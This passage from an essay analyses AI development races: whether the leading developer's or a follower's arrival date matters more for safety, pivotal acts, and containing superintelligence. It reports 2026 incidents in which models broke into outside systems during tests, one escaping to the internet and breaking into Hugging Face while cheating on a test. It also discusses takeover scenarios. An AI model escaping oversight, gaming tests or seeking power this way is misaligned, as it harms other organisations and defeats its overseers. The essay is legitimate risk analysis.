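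Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion about speed, because an improvement can't help build the next system until the current cycle ends, however much research a developer does in that cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of three months, a small gain takes at least five months to double (3 × ln 2 / ln 1.5 ≈ 5.1). More researchers can bring the developer closer to that limit but not past it.

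Software is one of three loops that Davidson and colleagues describe. In the second, AI designs better chips, which takes many months to have an effect because factories have to adopt the designs and produce enough chips. In the third, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years. The table gives their estimates of how likely progress is to accelerate and how many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) each loop could add to effective compute before it reached physical limits.

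| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop and the earlier ones accelerate progress | Added orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months | About 50% | 13 |
| Chip technology | Many months | About 75% | 6 |
| Chip production | Years | About 90% | 5, and 9 more with solar power from space |

These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles. If the past relationship between effective compute and ability holds, the 13 orders of magnitude for software would produce about four jumps in ability, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

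The kind of intelligence explosion affects who can keep a lead. A software explosion could happen inside one company, and Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely start in the United States and concentrate power in whoever owned the chips and algorithms. A chip-technology explosion would also involve suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. An explosion that needed new factories would favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China, and the wait for those factories would give followers time to catch up. If a leader exhausted its software improvements in six months, it would then wait years for new factories, and a follower three months behind would finish its own software improvements long before they opened.

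### When would the gap be decisive?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in capability large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether the leading project would gain one by comparing the takeoff, which is the time AI takes to get from roughly human level to superintelligence, with the lag between that project and the next one.

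If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it together, without any getting far enough ahead to dominate the others. A takeoff of months or a few years could have either outcome. Judging from past technology races, Bostrom thought the leader would probably be a few months to a few years ahead of its nearest rival. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States, and the United States launched a satellite about four months after the Soviet Union.

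In 2026, the strongest followers' measured lags were one to seven months, at the short end of Bostrom's range. A takeoff would have to last less than a month for the leader to finish before any of them started. In the example above it lasts six months, so the follower starts when the leader is halfway through. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a 20% chance that a software explosion would fit more than ten years of AI progress into less than one year. If that explosion lasted most of the year, a follower three months behind would still start before the leader finished.

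Bostrom's comparison doesn't settle the matter, though, because a leader halfway through its takeoff might already be strong enough to stop the follower. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider algorithmic progress at 5 to 1,000 times its ordinary speed. At the highest rate, a three-month lead could amount to 250 years of ordinary progress. Nobody can say what that much progress would achieve, or whether it is possible. Yet in both of the scenario's endings, the American and Chinese AI systems strike a deal, so the leader doesn't simply defeat the follower.

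Several developers are close together, which is one reason to doubt that any of them would get a decisive advantage. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the research effort of AI systems could grow 25-fold a year if recent trends continue, because each year running the systems takes a tenth as much computing power and the chips that run them provide 2.5 times as much. If every developer's AI workforce grew at that rate, the leader would have 25^(1/4), or about 2.2, times the workforce of a follower three months behind. Three such followers together would have about a third more than the leader, so the leader's advantage in research effort would not be decisive by the definition above.

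The result is very different if software improves ten times faster than usual while the supply of chips grows as before. Over three months, the leader's workforce would grow to about 400 times that of a follower that had not yet sped up (10^2.5 × 2.5^0.25 ≈ 400). Even thirty such followers combined would have a far smaller workforce than the leader. A gap of a few months therefore protects against a dominant leader only if the explosion is slow or soon reaches a ceiling.

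A large research advantage also has to become physical power before it can defeat a state. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses claims that a superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because rivals could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Other writers cited in the paper think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Even with a finished design, three months is not long to build a missile defence. But a leader might be able to win through cyberattacks or persuasion, which depend far less on factories.

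States might also intervene before the leader had won. The three risks in the paper's title are that a rival overtakes the country that started the race, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of the AI. The risk of war follows directly from the idea of decisive advantage. A government that believed a rival was about to become unbeatable would have a reason to attack the rival's data centres first, even if the belief was wrong.

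Rendall and colleagues see reasons for doubt here too. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear-armed country is extremely dangerous. They think an attack would be especially likely if the other side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. But in Burtsev's model a developer can cross the threshold before the acceleration becomes visible, so a rival government might know too little to act at the start, when an attack would be most useful. The leader's own government could act more easily, since it can inspect or halt a company at home without starting a war.

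### How strong is the feedback so far?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses ratings made by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of development, so the large rise in automation had not yet produced a comparable rise in progress.

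The same month, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that does clearly specified research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Such a system can save researchers a lot of time, but Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

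Cunningham and colleagues collect other signs of the trend:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to running coding models rose 100-fold in six months.
- Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025.
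- Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

Most of these figures measure how much AI does, or how helpful people feel it is. For an explosion, what matters is how much faster the next model arrives. Cunningham and colleagues try to connect the two with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On their estimate, a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's ECI by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so 1% more effort has gone with 1% more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, the extra 0.065 points must then add at least 1% to research effort, which means that

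1% / 0.065 ≈ 15% per ECI point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If AI added almost nothing to productivity then and quadruples it now, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9%.

The 9% gain is below the 15% threshold, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain even lower. But 9% is an average since early 2025, and they say the gain per point has been rising.

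The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency rises tenfold a year, an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, while research effort still triples, the same effort produces about twice as much progress and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, OpenAI's 100-fold rise in coding use suggests that research effort now grows much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation identifies what companies should measure, but the current numbers are too uncertain to show whether companies have passed the threshold.

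Davidson and Houlden's estimate is just as close to the threshold for accelerating progress. They calculate that each doubling of research input yields 1.2 doublings of software output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Progress accelerates if the true number is above 1. Davidson and colleagues base their odds of about 50% for a software explosion on this estimate.

METR's November finding that speed at Anthropic had very roughly doubled is newer than all of these estimates. It is stronger evidence of a speed-up than a staff survey, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will sustain itself, because a one-time jump would look the same at first. Well-specified tests may also exaggerate the speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to accelerate first on tasks that computers can easily check, and progress on those tasks might not carry over to the broader abilities that superintelligence requires.

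Whether the finding implies a longer lead depends on how fast other companies progress. Suppose the leader now progresses at twice the ordinary speed, and a follower three months behind stays at the ordinary speed. The leader makes the next 24 months of ordinary progress in 12 months. The follower takes 27 months to reach the same point, so the lead grows from 3 months to 15. If the follower's research also doubles in speed when it reaches the leader's present level, the lead stays at 3 months. OpenAI, Google and Meta have not published the comparable figures that would help distinguish these cases.

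## Why might the follower's date matter more for safety?

Even if the leader keeps its own superintelligence under control, a follower may soon endanger everyone by building a similar system and losing control of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, set out an influential version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He thinks a careful leader has to stop every other developer before a careless one catches up.

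### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

The argument has five steps:

1. Once one developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, others soon can too. Yudkowsky expected five others within two years, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms.
2. At least one of those developers will be careless. His example was Facebook AI Research (FAIR), a laboratory of the company now called Meta, which he imagined arriving six months after the leader.
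3. A leader that builds only a weak, safe system does not stop the careless one. A sponge is also very safe, but building a sponge doesn't stop FAIR.
4. The leader must therefore use its AI, while it is still ahead, for a pivotal act, which is a single large action that stops anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's example is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processors that train AI.
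5. No AI is both strong enough for a pivotal act and too weak to be dangerous. The leader has to align a system that could kill everyone if the alignment failed.

Yudkowsky uses burning all GPUs as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, not as a recommendation. His reason for the fifth step is that the leader's rivals are roughly as capable as the leader and would resist. If a weak system could stop them, people could probably stop them today.

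On this argument, the follower is the first careless developer to reach superintelligence, and its arrival date, T_F, is the deadline. By then the leader must have aligned a strong enough system and completed the pivotal act. The leader can do some of the alignment work on weaker systems before T_L, but Yudkowsky thinks many problems appear only once a system is dangerously capable. The leader has to solve those problems between T_L and T_F. If that takes nine months and the pivotal act takes one more, a leader with a six-month lead is four months late. Slowing only the follower by four months would give the leader enough time. Slowing both developers by four months would give the leader longer to prepare, but its lead would still be six months, which is too short for the remaining work.

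Researchers disagree about how much alignment work has to wait until T_L. Paul Christiano co-invented a training method that made ChatGPT possible and later headed safety at the US testing centre CAISI. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky, he agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first try that really counts, but thinks they can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures with weaker systems. The more he is right, the less the length of the lead matters. If all the alignment work could be done in advance, the leader would need only enough time between today and T_F, plus a lead long enough to act.

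The follower's date, T_F, is also a deadline only if humanity survives the leader's superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that if the leader fails on its first critical try at alignment, everyone dies at T_L, before the follower's date arrives.

### How soon could others follow?

In 2026, more than five followers are within about seven months of the best released models, so Yudkowsky's estimate of five others within two years looks cautious. The lags may be longer for superintelligence, since a leader's research could speed up more than its followers'. But nothing about today's market suggests that one developer will be alone for long.

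Christiano objects that the level of ability needed to destroy the world may rise over time. He expects AI to improve gradually, so that before any system can overpower humanity with exotic technology, slightly weaker systems will either have killed people in more ordinary ways or have greatly advanced human research. A follower a year behind the leader has roughly the system that the leader had a year earlier, but the rest of the world has since had a year of better AI. A system that could have defeated the previous year's defences might fail against the current ones. The follower would then become dangerous some time after it matches the leader's old system, or perhaps not at all.

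But gradual progress can still be fast. Christiano thinks the world could go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, with a real chance of only months. A comment published with *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that improvement could be gradual until AI can do research by itself and then jump to superintelligence, because it may be hard to stop in between. If a follower is six months behind and the world needs two years to build up its defences, Christiano's objection offers little reassurance.

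### Would one of them be careless?

With enough followers, none of them has to be especially reckless. Suppose each follower that builds a superintelligence has a 10% chance of losing control of it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n followers loses control is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^n,

which is 41% for five followers and 65% for ten. This probably overstates the risk, because developers use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. Still, a careful leader can't feel safe just because each of its rivals is fairly careful.

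Meta, Yudkowsky's own example, has changed considerably since 2022. His evidence then was that the leaders of FAIR, Meta's AI lab, "vocally disdain all talk of AGI safety". That is a critic's description, and he didn't name or quote the leaders. By 2026 Meta had a new laboratory, new leaders and a written safety policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Yudkowsky was writing about the last of these.

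Meta also publishes its test results. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) found that the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold in some areas before Meta added safeguards. For loss of control, it stayed at "moderate or lower". Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to that level in every area. This work shows that Meta does not dismiss these risks entirely, although it wrote both the rules and the report.

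In September 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also backed independent evaluators and said Meta had committed to using most of its computing power to serve people instead of racing towards AI that improves itself. These are real changes from the attitude Yudkowsky described. However, delaying a release does little to prevent a system from escaping while the company is using it internally.

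Zuckerberg made these points while rejecting a coordinated slowdown. He believes each company has the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He had earlier warned against any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month", according to Business Today's *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*. Meta has also refused to sign the European Union's code of conduct for AI developers.

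His main argument is that people won't use agents that ignore their instructions, so a company that neglects alignment will lose customers. This is probably true of failures that customers can see. But four years earlier, Christiano wrote that developers will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, and so won't have to solve it until it is too late. Customers would still buy a system that behaves well because it is not yet strong enough to do otherwise.

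Meta is therefore a weaker example of a careless developer than it was in 2022. But it is now a better example of a capable follower, because its leaders say they are aiming for superintelligence and it has the computing power to make a serious attempt. A developer that takes some precautions while trying very hard to build superintelligence may be more dangerous than one that takes few precautions but isn't trying to build it.

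No other company is an obvious replacement for FAIR in the argument, partly because the leaders have had serious lapses too. Digital Trends' *Meta confirms its AI hacked another company’s system* describes four incidents that companies disclosed within a few weeks in the summer of 2026. Models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Three incidents involved the same outside testing company, which had left a route to the internet open. In the fourth, an OpenAI model found its own route to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test.

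*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the people who tested GPT-6 Astra told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI was at or near the front at the time. If the leader is careless, its arrival date, T_L, is the deadline, and the follower's date hardly matters. *AGI Ruin* is most useful if the leader is clearly more careful than the developers behind it, but the record from 2026 shows only modest differences between the companies.

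### Open-weight models

Yudkowsky also wrote that if somebody managed to stop FAIR, an "eager open-source collaborative" might destroy the world a year later. Open-weight models make it easier for such followers to catch up, because they can download a model instead of training one. Once any developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, everyone with the hardware to run it effectively reaches that level of capability on the same day.

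Meta released Muse Spark Open, a large open-weight model, on 15 October 2026. Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Training such a model takes a data centre. Muse Spark Open is far from superintelligent, and a single copy on a desk can do much less than thousands of copies in a data centre. But an open release lets people use a model they could not have built.

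An open release can be risky even if the developer is careful, because the developer doesn't control what happens next. Meta gave its model extra safety training because other people can modify and run it themselves, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). The same access lets them train the safety behaviour away, and Meta can't take the model back if it later finds a dangerous ability. The date Meta releases the weights may therefore matter more than how careful Meta is.

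Meta now generally keeps its most advanced models closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. This keeps a gap between the date Meta reaches a capability and the date everyone else does. How long the gap lasts depends on when Meta, or one of the Chinese developers that compete with it, decides that an equally capable model is ordinary enough to release openly.

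### The second-placed developer may not be the one that matters

The deadline is the earliest arrival date among the developers that would lose control of their systems. The nearest follower sets it only if that follower is careless. Here is an invented example with five developers:

| Developer | Arrival, in months after the leader | Would it keep control? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Yes |
| B | 2 | Yes |
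| C | 5 | Yes |
| D | 9 | No |
| E | 20 | No |

A leads its nearest follower, B, by two months, but the careful developers have nine months before D arrives. Slowing B by a year would not extend that deadline. Persuading D to take A's precautions would move it from month 9 to month 20. If B dropped its own precautions to catch A, the deadline would fall to month 2.

E may be much more reckless than D, but that doesn't matter until E can cross the threshold. The relevant follower is therefore the least careful developer among those able to build the system, so a large technology firm that enters late deserves attention. Many small groups might take fewer precautions than Meta or xAI, but very few of them have hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

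The set of able developers grows because better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of matching an earlier system. Suppose the leader spends K on its superintelligence, another group has a fixed budget of B, and the cost falls by a factor of r a year. The group can afford to match the leader after

ln(K / B) / ln r years.

If the leader spent $10 billion, a group with $10 million needs the cost to fall a thousandfold. That takes three years if r is 10 and a little over six if r is 3. Both rates are within the range of estimates for recent progress. The calculation ignores skills and secrecy, but it illustrates why a deal with a fixed list of rivals wouldn't solve the problem. After a deal with D, the deadline becomes E's arrival, and by then there may be an F that didn't exist when the leader made the deal.

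Yudkowsky likewise concludes that if the large companies all refrain, they only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere. A delay could still be valuable if people use the time well. The formula assumes that the leader's original system would still be dangerous several years later, which Christiano doubts.

### Could safe AI protect people from unsafe AI?

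Christiano proposes many smaller improvements as an alternative to a pivotal act. He argues that an aligned AI can help with alignment research, demonstrate convincingly what unaligned AI could do, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned system might otherwise exploit to grow. Free energy means easy opportunities, such as insecure computers an AI could take over or profitable work that no other AI is doing yet. None of these uses would stop every other developer by itself, but each could reduce the chance that a careless developer causes a catastrophe, and together they might reduce it a lot.

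This also answers Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, which could be true but matter little if no single act has to be decisive. Christiano also expects useful systems to come before catastrophically dangerous ones. He thinks that by the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it can greatly speed up alignment research too. So the leader has options between a harmless but useless system and one that could kill everyone.

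The argument that a weak system could do only what people can already do is also less convincing for persuasion than for destroying chips. Nobody today can show a government an AI that escapes from a secure laboratory and copies itself if no such AI exists. A system somewhat stronger than today's could provide such evidence, even if it were too weak to destroy anything itself.

Some people go further and argue that better AI, if careful developers have it first, can protect against worse AI. A comment on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), an essay by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, suggests three ways this could work. The leader's AI could provide direct defences, such as vaccines against an engineered virus. It could deter attacks by shutting down any AI that tries to harm people, or help rivals reach agreements. The leader could also use its commercial advantage to grow faster than everyone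 else, so that its defences keep improving.

If this is right, an earlier arrival by the leader (T_L) can be good for safety. If a careless follower will arrive at the start of 2030 whatever the leader does, a careful leader that arrives at the start of 2029 has a year to prepare defences, while one that arrives in late 2029 has only a few weeks. But the follower's date usually isn't fixed. A leader that hurries may also speed up a follower that copies it, which would remove the extra time.

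Defence can also be slower than attack even when the defenders are ahead. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, Mozilla had already published the security fixes, but they didn't protect people who had not yet received them. Biological attacks could be worse, since a vaccine has to reach billions of people and a virus spreads by itself. The commenter who argued for defence conceded that attackers often have the advantage, and that a careful project might fall behind less careful ones because safety work takes time.

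Christiano's case is strongest when the follower is several years behind and better software can handle the threats. If the follower is only six months behind, the leader may have designed a good defence but not yet installed it. Defences that work against any attacker, such as secure software and stockpiles of protective equipment, can be installed before the leader reaches superintelligence, and a country that does this needs a shorter lead.

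### What planning a pivotal act would do to the race

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably cause extinction. But he rejects Yudkowsky's conclusion that the first developer should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware.

His main objection is that planning such an attack creates risks before it happens. A company that plans to attack its rivals has to hire people willing to do that, and they may distrust other organisations and eventually each other. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them, and people in a hurry make mistakes. The rivals will learn about the plan when employees leave. They then have reason to fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and so to race harder and take more risks.

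A leader that plans a pivotal act may bring T_F forward and make the followers less careful, which would shorten the lead that the plan depends on. If rivals respond to the threat by cutting six months of safety testing, a leader with a six-month lead loses all of it before doing anything. Secrecy could prevent this for a while, but a company with thousands of employees would have trouble keeping such a secret.

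Christiano adds that a company able to destroy everyone else's chips could also dictate a new world order, so states would correctly see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be and how strongly governments would respond. A pivotal act might therefore fail, or start a war, even if the leader had aligned its AI perfectly. If it succeeded, everyone would have to trust the company that carried it out.

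None of this shows that the other developers will stop by themselves. Critch agrees, and in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) he proposes getting the same result through many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can shut down equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. One state might design the devices while others install them in their own territory. He supports developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AI companies to plan or control them.

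Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He pointed out that it would require monitoring the world's computers and deciding what to do about countries that refused. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how drastic any sufficient measure would be. This is a fair criticism of Critch's example, which Critch admits needs many more details. It does much less to weaken Critch's point about who should act, because a government that inspects data centres under a law is still less alarming than a company that attacks them.

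Critch's route takes longer, however. States would have to negotiate, pass laws and build equipment, and they could hardly do this within a lead of six months, so most of the work would have to be done before T_L. A pivotal act appeals to some people because it seems to need only one organisation and could begin on the day the leader's system works.

### Would governments act after a warning?

If governments would step in once they saw clear evidence of danger, the leader wouldn't have to stop a careless follower itself. It could show its system to officials, who could order the follower to stop, or send inspectors if it refused. Critch expects that before AGI, companies will develop surprising abilities they could demonstrate to influential outsiders. Christiano thinks this kind of ordinary political influence is much more likely to work than Yudkowsky does.

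Neither of them is very confident. Christiano conceded in 2022 that there may be no agreed alarm before AI becomes dangerous, and that the world could respond to a clear risk in a totally unproductive way. The COVID-19 pandemic had lowered his confidence that people rise to such challenges. A commenter on Critch's essay objected that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Stopping powerful AI everywhere would also take cooperation between rival states, which has often failed on easier problems.

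The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a partial test. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says it followed almost the same course that an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. It was about as clear a warning as possible without mass casualties. Yet Rodriguez, writing later in 2026, described the prevailing policy as letting the companies race and trusting them to slow down if things became dangerous.

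The weak response counts against relying on governments, but a break-in that killed nobody is a poor guide to how they would react to a real disaster. Even if officials are convinced at once, they may need years to prepare a response. In the same lectures, Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, and says the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, so that it has the security and institutions to stop later. He still favors shared safety standards and international coordination over a pivotal act.

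A government can also make the problem worse by slowing the wrong developers. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States should prepare now for AI that automates AI research, partly by investing in resilience and in technology for verifying agreements. One of their conditions is that no measure should systematically disadvantage the more cautious companies and countries. A law that only careful developers obey would slow A, B and C in the example above, but not D. D would still arrive in the same month, and the others would have less time to prepare for it.

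## When does the leader's date matter more?

The simplest reason to worry about the leader's date, T_L, is that the follower's date is irrelevant if the leader's system has already caused a catastrophe. The leader's results also help followers catch up, a leader with an aligned AI might protect everyone else, and whoever arrives first may gain a lot of power. Some of these are reasons to care more about how careful the leader is, or who it is, than about when it arrives.

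### The first dangerous system

Until a follower has a system capable of causing a catastrophe, all of the risk comes from the leader. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 fits this pattern because the agents belonged to OpenAI, not a latecomer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of agents with the same misalignment but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried in September that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's guess, but if he is right, the danger begins when the most advanced developer has such agents, and followers would pose the same danger some months later.

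Delaying T_L gives people longer to prepare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that if AI development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, or use it for safety work, before stronger systems replace it. A delay helps only if researchers can learn something from the existing systems, and Amodei thinks they now can. Slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when studying the alignment of the available models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

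However, the first dangerous system may not be the one that causes the catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that these risks arise more than once. The first AGI might be aligned well enough, and serious misalignment might appear only in later, stronger systems. People might also prevent misuse for years and then fail when the technology or the people in charge change.

Bostrom distinguishes step risks from state risks. A step risk comes from making a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence. A state risk builds up for as long as a situation lasts, such as a world in which several companies run superintelligences. T_L is the date to prepare for if most of the danger is a step risk, but if most of it is a state risk, T_L is only when the danger starts to build up. Suppose every developer with a superintelligence has the same small chance of losing control of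 it each month. In the two years after T_L, the leader runs its system for 24 months, while five followers that arrive six months later run theirs for a total of 90 months. Most of the risk in those two years then comes from the followers.

### How the leader's results pull followers forward

Even someone who worries only about followers may have reason to slow the leader, because followers learn from what the leader does. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released R1, which reproduced many of o1's results. DeepSeek gave its model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics questions, and reinforced the reasoning that led to correct ones. OpenAI had not published its method, but its results showed everybody that training a model to reason was worth the effort, and a simple version of that training turned out to be enough.

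Let k be the share of a leader's delay that passes on to the follower. It is 1 if the follower can do nothing until the leader has shown how, and 0 if the follower would have arrived on the same day anyway. Suppose OpenAI had announced o1 six months later, in March 2025, and k was 0.5. DeepSeek's R1 would have come out three months later, in April 2025, one month behind o1 instead of four. Slowing the leader delays the follower whenever k is above 0, but it also shortens the lead unless k is 1.

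Nobody knows what k was in this case, and it may have been close to 0. The method works only if the model already gets some answers right, because otherwise there are no correct answers to reward. By late 2024 several developers had models that were good enough, so one of them might well have succeeded at about the same time without o1. Followers would arrive soon after a leader if they copied it, but also if they and the leader all became able to do the same thing at about the same time.

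The pull also depends on what followers can see. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research. It began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also said it generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, to avoid speeding up the field. Followers can't try to copy a model they don't know about, although its methods may still leak. The pull therefore mostly starts with the leader's announcement, which may come months after T_L.

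A leader could weaken the pull by keeping quiet for longer, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that secrecy conflicts with the openness that public debate and accountability require. Secrecy would also mean that the first dangerous system existed without outsiders knowing to prepare for it.

### Protection from the leader's AI

Like Christiano, Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built or maliciously used AI (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

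The leader's AI would have to stay aligned while competing with systems that have no such limits, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that an aligned system would necessarily remain aligned under that pressure. AI systems that don't give priority to gaining power may lose influence to those that do, so the owners of an aligned system would be tempted to loosen its restraints. Rendall and colleagues also fear that apparent success would make companies and governments complacent, just as many states behave as if deterrence will work forever because the world has avoided nuclear war so far.

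Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe some dangers that don't come from a rogue system, including a preventive war between states, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems because those who don't use them can't compete. An aligned AI might give good advice about all three, but people would still have to negotiate treaties and pass laws, which takes time, particularly in democracies.

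An earlier T_L gives more protection only to the extent that T_F doesn't also move earlier, so this argument is more about the size of the lead than about T_L itself.

### Who holds the power

Even if every developer solved alignment completely, it would still matter who had the first superintelligence, because an aligned system does what its developers intend, and they may intend to take power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this misuse as a separate catastrophic risk and note that it may be more likely in worlds where AI takeover is less likely. An AI that stays under its owners' control is a more dependable tool for them. A democracy getting there first would not necessarily prevent misuse. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators within the United States.

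When developers are only a few months apart, a short delay to one of them can change who reaches superintelligence first. In that sense, the leader's date matters even if everyone's AI is safe.

But being first by a few months may not bring much power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as numbered capability levels. A state with level-30 AI might dominate one with level-15 AI, but not necessarily one with level-29 AI. They also doubt that a state could get far enough ahead, because its rivals could steal the model or attack the data centres. People generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can withstand the highest-priority operations of well-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a company is very unlikely to reach security level 4 or 5 through a few months of quick fixes.

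This objection is convincing if progress is steady. But if an intelligence explosion turned a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, who leads could matter more than anything else about the race except whether the leader's AI was aligned.

### One formula for both dates

The case for the leader's date and the case for the follower's can go into one formula. Let p_L be the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe, and p_F the chance that the follower's system would cause one if nobody stopped it. Let q be the chance that nothing prevents or contains the follower's system. People avoid a catastrophe from the leader with probability 1 − p_L and one from the follower with probability 1 − q·p_F, so

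total risk = 1 − (1 − p_L)(1 − q·p_F).

Suppose p_L is 10% and p_F is 40%. These numbers are invented, but a follower might be more dangerous. It may care less about safety to begin with, or it may take risks because it is losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory race in which people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

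The table gives the total risk for four values of q, and how many percentage points people would save by halving either developer's risk.

| q | Total risk | Saved by halving p_L | Saved by halving p_F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13.6% | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 19% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 28% | 4 | 9 |
| 1 | 46% | 3 | 18 |

If the world has a 90% chance of preventing or containing the follower's system, making the leader safer helps more than twice as much as making the follower safer. If the chance is 50%, the follower matters more than twice as much. The two are equal when

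p_L = q·p_F,

which here means q = 0.25. Since q can't be above 1, making the follower safer can save more only if the follower is more dangerous than the leader. Someone who thinks all the companies are about equally careful should therefore worry more about the leader, at least if there is only one follower.

Nobody has tried to contain a superintelligence, so q is hard to estimate. It probably falls as the lead gets longer, because the leader and governments have more time to build defences. Suppose, for illustration, that every six months of lead halves q. A six-month lead then gives q = 0.5, and a lead of about 20 months gives q = 0.1. The lags of one to seven months that researchers measured in 2026 would give values between roughly 0.9 and 0.45, and the follower's date matters more across that whole range. If good defences took only weeks to build, the same lags could put q well below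 0.25.

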